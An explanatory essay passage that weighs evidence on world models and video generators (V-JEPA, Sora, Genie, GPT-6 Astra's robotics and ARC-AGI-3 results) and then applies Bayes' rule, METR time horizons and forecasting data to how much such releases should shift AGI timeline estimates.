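Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a group that included LeCun, tested V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They borrowed their method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. V-JEPA watched pairs of similar clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that passes behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes. At each moment it predicted the representation of the coming frames, and the researchers measured its surprise:

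surprise = ‖ E′(what happened) − P(E(what came before)) ‖

Each test item paired a physically possible clip with an impossible one, and V-JEPA got the pair right if its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip. It was right 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each. Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance. V-JEPA was good at detecting that an object had disappeared but much weaker on collisions.

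A network trained to predict pixels scored close to chance on the same tests, as one would expect from LeCun's argument. Large language models that accept video did no better, but they had to answer in words, so they may have failed partly because they had trouble understanding the question.

V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on the original test is weaker support than it seems, because it was partly due to the simplicity of the scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with more complex computer-generated scenes. It checks whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. People were almost always right, while most of the models did about as well as guessing.

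Predicting pixels also doesn't seem to prevent a network from representing physics. In experiments by Esmati and colleagues, probes detected whether a clip was physically possible more clearly in the video generator Wan than in a version of V-JEPA 2. This result and the surprise test result can both be right, because a probe finds information in a network, whereas the surprise test also requires the network to use that information in a prediction. But the results rule out the simple version of LeCun's claim, in which a generator learns only how things look.

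### Planning a robot's movements with V-JEPA 2

Efficiency is a better argument for JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot footage to teach a predictor how a robot arm's movements change the scene. To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, and searches for the action a that minimises

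‖ P(E(now), a) − E(goal) ‖

It tries hundreds of candidate movements inside the model, keeps the most promising, tries variations on them and carries out the best one. Then it looks again and repeats the process.

The researchers ran V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and a box in 65 per cent. For these tasks it needed intermediate pictures of the grasp and the approach as well as a picture of the final goal. The researchers also used a version of the video generator Cosmos, adapted to the robot, to plan actions. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the cup task.

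V-JEPA 2's developers ran this comparison themselves, against a single rival they chose. Still, a fifteenfold difference in planning time is large, and generating a full picture for every candidate movement is obviously wasteful. The result favours LeCun's choice of what to predict. It also supports Hassabis and Li on one point, since V-JEPA 2 learned most of its model of the world from video.

### What a theorem about general agents proves

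This leaves open whether a general agent needs a world model at all. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prove that it does under certain assumptions.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which fixed probabilities determine what each action leads to. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals can have up to n stages, such as "reach the door, then the window, then the door again". For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ = 0 means the agent acts optimally.

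The proof shows how to recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Take a robot that throws a ball at a basket and scores with probability p, which the tester doesn't know. The tester asks it to choose between scoring at most k times in 100 throws and scoring more than k times. The robot's first move reveals which goal it has chosen, so the tester doesn't need to see any throws. If p is 0.7, a competent robot will choose "more than 60" when k is 60 and "at most 80" when k is 80. It switches when k is near 70, which tells the tester that p is about 0.7.

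The general result is that the estimate p̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101, and about 0.007 when n is 10,001. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not contain such a model, because they can choose the best action without estimating how likely it is to work.

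The theorem relies on assumptions that today's systems don't meet. Real agents see only part of their surroundings and can't always undo their actions, as when a robot breaks a cup. No existing system comes within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on every long goal. The theorem is therefore better read as a statement about what full generality would involve than as a finding about today's models.

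The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned. A chess program could satisfy the assumptions within chess after learning from lists of moves, and a robot could do so after years of trial and error without watching any video. The model also need not produce pictures or have the internal structure of a simulator, because the theorem guarantees only that someone could extract the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Genie, JEPA or a general-purpose model. It also doesn't show that having a world model makes a system a capable agent, since a video generator with a perfect model of the world could still be unable to pursue a goal.

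### How OpenAI moved away from Sora

OpenAI disbanded its first robotics team in 2020. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said a shortage of data had been holding the work back, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021). The company set up a new robotics team in 2024 and worked with the robot-maker Figure until February 2025.

Video offered a way round the shortage, because the internet holds far more footage of the physical world than any company could record with its own robots. OpenAI told Shao that its researchers assumed at the start of 2026 that the best route to robotics was to build on models like Sora. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports, without naming a source, that the plan was for a Sora-style model to accumulate physical intuition, which OpenAI would then distil into a policy for controlling robots.

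In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. This ended a planned deal, before any money was paid, in which Disney would have invested $1 billion and licensed more than 200 characters. Reuters reported that executives had debated Sora's future for some time because it used so much computing power, and that OpenAI was turning towards coding tools and corporate customers ahead of a possible stock-market listing. None of these reasons concerns what Sora had learned about physics.

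The research continued after the product closed. On 31 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's robotics team was hiring and that it had grown out of the world-simulation research led by Aditya Ramesh. By 13 November, OpenAI had disbanded that team. The robotics researchers joined the main research team, and the hardware and applied robotics staff moved to the product division. The company told Shao that it remained committed to robots, and it still plans to show its own humanoid in 2027.

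OpenAI explained the November reorganisation by citing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Those can't explain the closure of Sora, which OpenAI announced more than five months before releasing Astra. The two decisions are therefore not a single verdict on video models, since only the reorganisation has a stated technical reason. The closure may not be final, either. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes a plan to bring back the model, which OpenAI had cut along with other "side projects" that needed many servers.

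### GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120

The best-known evidence for OpenAI's technical reason comes from Nvidia. On 14 October, its researchers published a report called *Astranomy*, in which Astra controlled a simulated robot on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 object-handling tasks. Nobody had fine-tuned it on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives these figures from the report and the leaderboard:

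| System | Success rate | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 74.8% | About $36.40 per successful task |
| Astra choosing actions directly | 66.3% | About $1.96 per successful task; 18.6 seconds per decision |
| Best specialised policy on the leaderboard | 51.0% | Not given |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

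The widely quoted comparison of 74.8 with 51 per cent combines Nvidia's own result with a leaderboard entry that Nvidia did not run. Astra's lead was larger over the two specialised policies that Nvidia did run. One of those policies, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, belongs to the same family as a video generator tested on Physics-IQ, so its low score is some evidence against learning from video. But it is also far smaller and faster than Astra, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training data.

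The improvement over earlier general-purpose models was abrupt. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that when Anthropic tested such models in July on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, its best one succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a specialised policy. The article also describes a test in which the evaluation company Robocurve asked models to put a block in a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5 per cent of the time and Astra 95 per cent.

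### Where the robot results come from

Astra controls a robot through a harness, the software that passes it camera images and converts its decisions into movements. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed only the harness and raised Astra's score on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100. Keeping a full record of the attempt and interrupting long movements raised the score to 38.0. Most of the remaining gain came after they gave Astra information about the shape of the scene. When they added depth images, which show how far away each surface is, the gripper closed on nothing 16 times over 42 attempts, down from as many as 41.

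The effect is even larger on physical robots. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report that Astra, controlling real robot arms, succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 30 trials with their harness and 36.7 per cent with Robocurve's. Their harness finds each object in the camera images and reports its 3D position, so Astra didn't have to work out the positions from pixels.

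That detail complicates the case for the fourth position. Astra did not need a video generator, but it did much better when other software gave it an explicit description of the space around it. Li could reasonably say that this description supplies the spatial information she thinks language models lack, and Marcus could say that it supplies the structure he thinks they lack.

Pikus and colleagues also trained a much smaller open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to do the same tasks. Before training, it identified the right objects, destination and order in 95 per cent of simulated scenes, but only 36 per cent of its movement commands were correct. After it practised 40 simple tasks in a conventional physics simulator, its success rate on a two-armed version of RoboLab-120 rose from 8.3 to 74.0 per cent, slightly above Astra's 72.2. On the real arms, it matched Astra's 96.7 per cent at about a seventeenth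 of the cost.

These results suggest that pretraining on text and images can supply an understanding of the task, and that motor skill can come from a modest amount of practice. The practice did require a simulator, but programmers wrote its equations. The researchers work for Luma AI, which develops video generators, but they used no generated video in the training.

### What simulation hides

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team used Astra to guide a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or about 2 hours 46 minutes in all. The simulator paused its physics during every call, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one.

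Simulation also makes it easy to give a model more chances to complete a task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) let Astra study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9 per cent. The team found that safety and mechanical limits prevent physical robots from using extra time in this way to succeed more often, and that demonstrations are expensive to collect. Soft objects, precise contact and long tasks remained difficult.

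Astra showed the same weakness in two other tests. In a pilot study on a real two-armed robot, *VICTR* (2026) found that Astra was a capable planner but that specialised policies were better at physical execution. On *Embodied Playground* (2026), a benchmark of long physical puzzles, Astra succeeded in 13.8 per cent of cases at the first attempt and 19.9 per cent when allowed a second. It did best at building towers and almost always failed the tasks with a cube.

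Newer models are improving quickly, though not evenly. In a simulated humanoid benchmark that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and the original Astra 46.1. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano, but none of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine. The models consistently struggled with grasping, and whenever they managed to put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms.

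The results therefore support a narrower claim than OpenAI's. A general-purpose model can decide what a robot should do and, given enough time and the right software, guide its hand through many simple tasks. It is still unknown whether such a model can also acquire fast, reliable physical skill without learning from large amounts of video or robot data. The tests show that a company can reach this level without using a video generator to control the robot, but not that Astra learned without video, because its training data may have included a lot of it.

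### Astra's symbolic models in ARC-AGI-3

If AGI covers only cognitive tasks, poor manual dexterity matters less than whether a general-purpose model can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games.

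ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, so most of the points it lost under the Standard harness probably came from poor record-keeping rather than from failing to understand the games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher score to support its claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The Standard score is the right one for comparing different companies' models, but the Provider Adapter score better reflects what a user can get from Astra.

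ARC Prize also found that Astra solved the games by turning each one into a compact symbolic model, with its own shorthand for where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what it saw. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels.

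This is close to the stable records of objects and explicit rules that Marcus says an intelligent system needs. But Astra wrote those records itself when the task called for them, which counts against his view that developers have to supply the structure. He could reply that a neural network that writes and runs programs is the kind of hybrid he recommended.

Astra is also evidence that generated pictures are unnecessary, at least in these games, because it predicted what would happen next with rules and coordinates. ARC Prize cautions that its games are deterministic and tightly bounded, and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Astra's notes did not have to describe how a wet shirt folds, which is where someone who favours learning from video would expect a written model to fail.

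### Cost, a stock-market listing and the opposite bets

OpenAI had financial reasons to disband its robotics team regardless of what Astra could do, and an incentive to describe the cut as a scientific advance. Shao reports that the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and is preparing for a possible listing in early 2027. Altman had already told staff to abandon "side quests".

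Cost alone explains the details less well. OpenAI kept the researchers on robotics-related work within its main research team, kept its hardware staff and still plans its own humanoid. Independent groups had also published strong robot results with Astra weeks before the news came out. The likeliest explanation is that Astra made a separate team look less necessary and the losses made OpenAI less willing to pay for one. Shao's article mentions no comparison between a Sora-based robot policy and Astra, so the decision shows where OpenAI expects faster progress, not that the video route had failed.

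Many roboticists don't expect general-purpose models to take over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), Shi still sees a place for small specialised models, because large ones are slow and the robot would need a constant connection to a remote server. Russ Tedrake, who runs the robotics company Walden Robotics, argues that firms with robots already working in factories have experience that AI laboratories lack. Pete Florence's company, Generalist, trains its models on large amounts of physical data. Understanding Robots reports that one of these models, when told to put a block in a covered bowl, removed the cover without being asked. Anthropic's Opus 5 later completed the same task by direct control, but it took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for a specialised model.

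Investors have also backed the other side. AMD bought World Labs, for example, and LeCun's AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026. These deals show that well-informed people take world models seriously, but they are weak evidence about AGI. AMD sells the chips that these models run on, and World Labs could earn back its price through games, design and film without bringing general intelligence any closer. AMI's investors are also betting against generating pixels.

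Google DeepMind, the company most visibly committed to generated worlds, is also bringing them closer to its language models. In its Genie 4 announcement, quoted by The Indian Express, the company called "hybrid world models" a promising path, with code and language models supplying the logical structure and Genie the sensory detail. This fits Hassabis's 2025 plan for Gemini itself to become the world model. It also narrows his disagreement with OpenAI, since both companies now give a general-purpose model the central role. The remaining dispute is whether that model reasons or acts better when it can use a simulation made of pixels. Google DeepMind could test this by giving Gemini the same tasks with and without Genie.

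## How much a release should move a timeline estimate

Most people who hear about a new world model have no such test. They have a few clips, a description of the system and its developer's claim about AGI, and they have to decide whether to change their timeline estimate. Probability theory has a rule for making that decision. The rule shows which questions matter, though it doesn't determine what anyone should believe about Genie.

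### Bayes' rule with a release as the evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that AGI will exist by a certain date, and let E be the release of a video model of a certain quality. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

- P(H) / P(not H) is the prior odds, meaning the odds on AGI before the release. A 30 per cent chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.
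- P(E | H) / P(E | not H) is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the release was if AGI is that near with how probable it was if AGI is further off.
- P(H | E) / P(not H | E) is the posterior odds, meaning the odds on AGI after the release.

In this invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2032. She thinks a video model as good as the one just announced was 60 per cent likely to appear by now if AGI will arrive by the end of 2032, and 50 per cent likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so her odds rise from 0.43 to 0.51, which is a probability of 0.51/1.51, or about 34 per cent.

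If no such model had appeared, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and her estimate should have fallen to about 26 per cent. Her figures gave the release a 53 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5). Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible new estimates average 30 per cent, her starting estimate. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) puts it, "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update". She should therefore raise her estimate now if she already knows that the next Genie will lead her to raise it.

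If she had thought the release equally likely whether AGI was near or decades off, the ratio would have been 1 and her estimate would have stayed at 30 per cent, however good the pictures were. Even a surprising release can leave the estimate unchanged, if it would have been equally surprising in both cases.

The rule also stops people from counting only the evidence that suits them. A critic who moved his estimate later because Sora could not shatter a glass properly was assuming that a model is more likely to get this right if AGI is near. He therefore has to move his estimate earlier when a later model does get it right. Enthusiasts who took the bite marks in Sora's burger as a reason to move their estimates earlier likewise have to move them later when a bitten biscuit stays whole.

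The release of a good video model and its failure to appear needn't change a timeline estimate by the same amount. Suppose such a model was 95 per cent likely if AGI is near and 90 per cent likely if it isn't. Its release would raise a 30 per cent estimate that AGI is near to only 31 per cent, but its absence would have cut the estimate to 18 per cent. Someone who expected steady progress should therefore change their estimate only slightly after each success, though an unexpected failure could justify a large change.

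Errors are easier to notice than their disappearance, which makes progress hard to track. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this point about Sora 2 in *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*. Once a model has solved a problem, viewers see nothing wrong and forget that earlier models failed at it.

### How people reacted to the releases

When OpenAI announced the first Sora, Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of the cloud-computing company Lambda, saw its improvement with more computing power as the strongest evidence yet that simple scaling would lead to AGI. He thought AGI was only one or two orders of magnitude away. Mowshowitz reported this view but disagreed, writing that Sora "did not update me much". He found it technically impressive but not unexpected.

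They could both have been applying Bayes' rule correctly, because someone who had doubted that scaling would work for video learned much more from Sora than someone who had expected it to work. But Balaban seems to have updated too much, since a model that generates good video could be fairly likely even if scaling alone never produces AGI.

Genie 3 impressed people but led to few stated forecasts. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google's Genie 3 Is What Science Fiction Looks Like* (2025) called it the most interesting AI release of the year. The article also suggested that Google DeepMind wants models that learn to render worlds to develop an internal model of reality, which would make them "world models" in both senses of the term.

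Two writers drew opposite conclusions from Sora 2. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport took the social app released with the model as a sign that OpenAI no longer expected to transform the economy soon. He argued that a company that still expected this would not be trying to make quick money from advertisements next to fake videos of historical figures wrestling. In *Slop implies capability*, Andy Masley wrote that the same videos showed how far AI had come. He thought the phrase "glorified autocomplete" stops being useful once it covers systems that can produce photorealistic video of anyone in any situation.

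Newport was reacting to a business decision and Masley to what the model could do, so their arguments are compatible. But the likelihood ratio for Newport's evidence is probably close to 1. In the forum discussion *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?*, one reply agreed with him that progress was stalling, while others pointed to motives OpenAI would have whether AGI was near or far, such as profit or a plan to build one app for everything. And if launching the app suggested that AGI was further off, then OpenAI's later decision to close it and concentrate on coding tools should have suggested that AGI was nearer.

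Genie 4 is only weeks old, and the reactions so far contain opinions about AGI but no dates. Schwartz writes in TechRadar that he has lost count of the demonstrations people have presented as signs of imminent AGI. Google called both Genie 3 and Genie 4 a "key stepping stone". If a company would say this about any good release, the statement is equally likely whether AGI is near or far, so it shouldn't change anyone's timeline estimate.

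### Forecasts around the release dates

No forecaster seems to have publicly attributed a change in their timeline to Genie 3, Sora 2 or Genie 4. Several changed their published forecasts at around the same time but gave other reasons.

Ryan Greenblatt gave unusually precise figures for how much he changed his timeline estimate in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which he wrote after OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same week as Genie 3. He lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 per cent, and by the start of 2033 from about 50 to 45 per cent.

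Greenblatt's main evidence was the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach eight hours by then. They fell well short, although progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate. His argument concerns software tasks, reinforcement learning and the size of training runs, and does not involve video.

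His change from 25 to 15 per cent lowers the odds from 0.33 to 0.18, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. For 2033, the ratio is about 0.82. The same evidence counted much more against the early date because reaching it would have required rapid progress that had not happened. Both updates are easy to check because he had said beforehand what rapid progress would look like.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* compares forecasts by people who have made at least two. In 2025, the year of Veo 3, Genie 3 and Sora 2, most of those who changed their estimates moved them later, and only one person moved theirs earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their estimate moved it earlier. But the chart groups the forecasts into four periods and combines somewhat different definitions of AGI, so readers can't use it to link a change to a particular release.

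The forecasting site Metaculus has asked since 2020 when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. Saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) show these community forecasts:

| Date of copy | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Video releases since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | – |
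| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | Veo 3, Genie 3 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | Not given | Sora 2, Project Genie |

The March 2026 figure comes from a copy held by Longterm Wiki. The median rose by more than two years in a period that ended four days after Genie 3 was announced, then hardly changed while OpenAI launched Sora 2. This doesn't show that Genie 3 made people expect AGI later, because GPT-5 came out the same week, the change may have happened months earlier, and 242 more people had joined the forecast since February. The table suggests that any effect of the video releases was too small to outweigh everything else.

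The August figures can also be used to convert percentage points into time. Metaculus forecasters put 25 per cent on a date before late November 2027 and 50 per cent on one before July 2032. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it grows by about 5.4 points a year, so an increase from 30 to 34 per cent equals moving the whole curve about nine months earlier. If the probability rises more slowly, the same four points equal a longer shift.

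### What counts as AGI in the forecasts

Greenblatt was forecasting the automation of AI research. Other forecasts cover all non-physical work, or include some physical work. A video model could matter for one of these milestones and be almost irrelevant to another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that excluded physical work. The survey asked panel members to forecast whether and when most of the panel would agree that a commercial system meeting its criteria exists. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

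The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. Combining the two expert figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). A robot that learned to fold shirts in Genie would not count towards this definition unless the training also improved its reasoning.

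Metaculus does require a robot. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, the system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, in which human judges ask difficult questions to try to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
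- score at least 75 per cent on every subject of a broad knowledge test and 90 per cent on average;
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system has to assemble the car only once, which is much less demanding than doing most physical jobs. But the assembly involves small parts and precise contact, which GPT-6 Astra had difficulty with in robot tests. The system must also be unified, so that it can, for instance, report on its progress while building the car. A language model, a video generator and a separate robot policy that developers had merely connected might not qualify.

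80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, criticises this definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind, so the car condition could delay the date until after AI can do remote jobs or help with science. Yet a system could meet every condition without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights.

When a definition has several requirements, the last one to fall sets the date. The chance of meeting a cognitive and a robotic requirement by a given date is:

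P(both) = P(cognitive) × P(robotic, given cognitive)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a 30 per cent chance to a milestone that requires both a cognitive and a robotic advance. Ana gives the cognitive part 60 per cent and, if that happens, the robotic part 50 per cent. Ben gives them 33 and 90 per cent. A new world model then improves the odds on the robotic part by a factor of 1.5 and has no effect on the cognitive part. Ana's 50 per cent becomes 60, and her overall estimate rises to 36 per cent. Ben's 90 per cent becomes 93, and his overall estimate rises only to 31. Ana's overall estimate rises about six times as much as Ben's because she considers the robotic part the bigger obstacle.

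Astra's results with robots make Ben's position more plausible than it was a year ago. If a general-purpose model can already guide a robot through many simple tasks, a machine that meets the cognitive requirements will probably be close to being able to assemble a model car.

If a milestone requires AI to be doing most physical work, not just to be capable of it, the time needed to build the robots adds a delay that no video model can remove. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that companies can copy software almost instantly, but factories have to build each robot from physical components. Even if robots became capable overnight, production would take time to catch up.

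### What forecasters measure

A release can influence a forecast only through something the forecaster pays attention to, and many forecasters pay attention to METR's time horizons. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict them, both experts and superforecasters expected the longest horizon at 80 per cent reliability to be about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours and six minutes in May, before the survey had closed.

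METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Written out, the curve is roughly:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

- t is the time the task takes an expert.
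- h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's main set of tasks it averages about 0.6.

If h is one hour, the model should complete about 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

Genie has no score of this kind because it doesn't write software. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, another common measure, combines models' scores on many benchmarks, so a world model that isn't tested on them can't raise it either. A new Genie release from Google therefore won't change a forecast based on these measures, unless the forecaster has reason to think it will improve the general-purpose models that are tested.

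In January, METR (2026) warned that a model's true time horizon could historically be about twice or half the estimate, with more uncertainty for the newest models. A gain of 10 or 20 per cent over the previous model therefore means little. METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the most popular input to timeline forecasts is becoming less informative as models improve.

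Software is also one of AI's strongest areas. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics competitions and scientific questions ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

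The low figures don't all reflect weak reasoning. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the benchmark's creators traced 75 per cent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that people took a median of 112 seconds on OSWorld's tasks and succeeded 73 per cent of the time, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40 per cent of the time. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

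A skill with a horizon 50 times shorter than software's would take log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings to reach software's current level. That is just under two years at one doubling every four months, but more than nine years at Tesla's rate. The levels METR measured are out of date, since the newest models in the comparison came out in early 2025. The differences in growth rate matter more here, but the evidence for them is thin, with Tesla as the only example of a machine moving through the physical world.

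A world model could make the biggest difference here. If practice in generated worlds doubled Tesla's rate of improvement, the nine years would become less than five. Nobody has shown an effect like that, and Waymo has published no figures on how much its Genie-based simulator improves its driving.

Watching video may be less of an obstacle than acting in the world. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67 per cent of questions about videos lasting 30 minutes to an hour. Video length predicted difficulty so poorly that METR didn't calculate a time horizon for this skill.

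### Reasons to move the estimate earlier

Balaban argued that scaling had worked for another kind of data. OpenAI likewise credited the first Sora's object permanence to scale. If one method works for text, images and video, a generally intelligent machine might need fewer new ideas than people had thought.

The size of this update depends on what someone believed before. Suppose AGI by a given date has a 34 per cent chance if scaling works for most kinds of data, and a 14 per cent chance if it works well only for text. A believer who is 80 per cent sure that scaling works broadly puts AGI by that date at 30 per cent (0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 14). A sceptic who is only 40 per cent sure puts it at 22 per cent. Both then see a video model whose release was twice as likely if scaling works broadly as if it works well only for text. The believer's estimate rises to 32 per cent and the sceptic's to 25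 per cent.

After Sora, people who had doubted that scaling would extend to video should have changed their timeline estimates the most. By the time of Genie 4, probably few forecasters still had much of that doubt. It is still unclear whether scaling teaches video models to follow physical laws and exact rules in addition to producing good pictures, and measured progress on following them has been uneven.

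Generated worlds may also be easing a bottleneck, if agents need more varied practice than hand-built worlds can offer. That bottleneck hardly exists for automated AI research, because an agent learning to program can practise on real software, and a computer can check whether the code works. Generated worlds have more to offer where practice is slow and breaks things, mostly in physical work.

If the milestone includes robots, the best of these arguments is that robots may come sooner. Jang and colleagues found that generated clips helped real robots perform new behaviours. Epoch AI also reports early signs that broad pretraining now produces better robots than training from scratch on each task. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. But broad pretraining can use text and images as well as video, and Astra's results suggest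 that much of the benefit does not require a video generator.

### Reasons to leave it alone

Many forecasters already assume that AI will keep improving quickly as developers add computing power and data. If they then move their estimates earlier for each impressive release, they count the same trend twice. For example, a forecaster might start with a 30 per cent probability of general intelligence by a given date and apply a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to each of Sora, Veo 3, Genie 3, Sora 2 and Genie 4. The ratios multiply to 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5, which raises the probability to 52 per cent.

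That calculation is valid only if each release was new evidence to someone who knew about the earlier ones. Anyone who had seen Sora and Veo 3 would have expected something like Sora 2 whether AGI was near or far. If the ratio is 1.2 for the first release and 1.02 for each of the other four, the estimate ends at 36 per cent. These ratios are invented too, but a forecaster who has moved 20 points because of video releases should be able to explain what new evidence each one added.

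The developer's choice of clips weakens the evidence further. Suppose one model gets a difficult scene right in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 5 per cent. If each developer generates 100 clips and publishes the best, the better model is almost certain to produce a good one, and the worse model has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The published clips therefore barely distinguish the two models, though a random sample of ten clips from each easily would.

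Mowshowitz applied the same caution to Sora 2. He described the official examples as heavily selected and noted that social media clips are selected too, often for being funny or breaking copyright. He also discussed a clip that reproduced a side mission from the game *Cyberpunk 2077* in great detail from a short prompt. The clip shows how much of its training footage Sora 2 could recall rather than what it could work out for itself.

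Video generation is less separate from language model research than it was in 2024, which weakens another objection, that progress in video reveals little about when language models will automate research or office work. Genie 4 depends on Gemini, Google DeepMind wants Gemini to become a world model, and OpenAI's robotics team grew out of its video research. So far, language models have made Genie more coherent, but nobody has shown that Genie makes a language model reason better.

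Video projects might even delay AGI by using computing power that language models could have used. The size of the delay is easy to estimate under a simple assumption. If a laboratory's computing power for language models doubles every year and a video project takes a share s of it, the language models fall behind by:

delay = log₂(1 / (1 − s)) years

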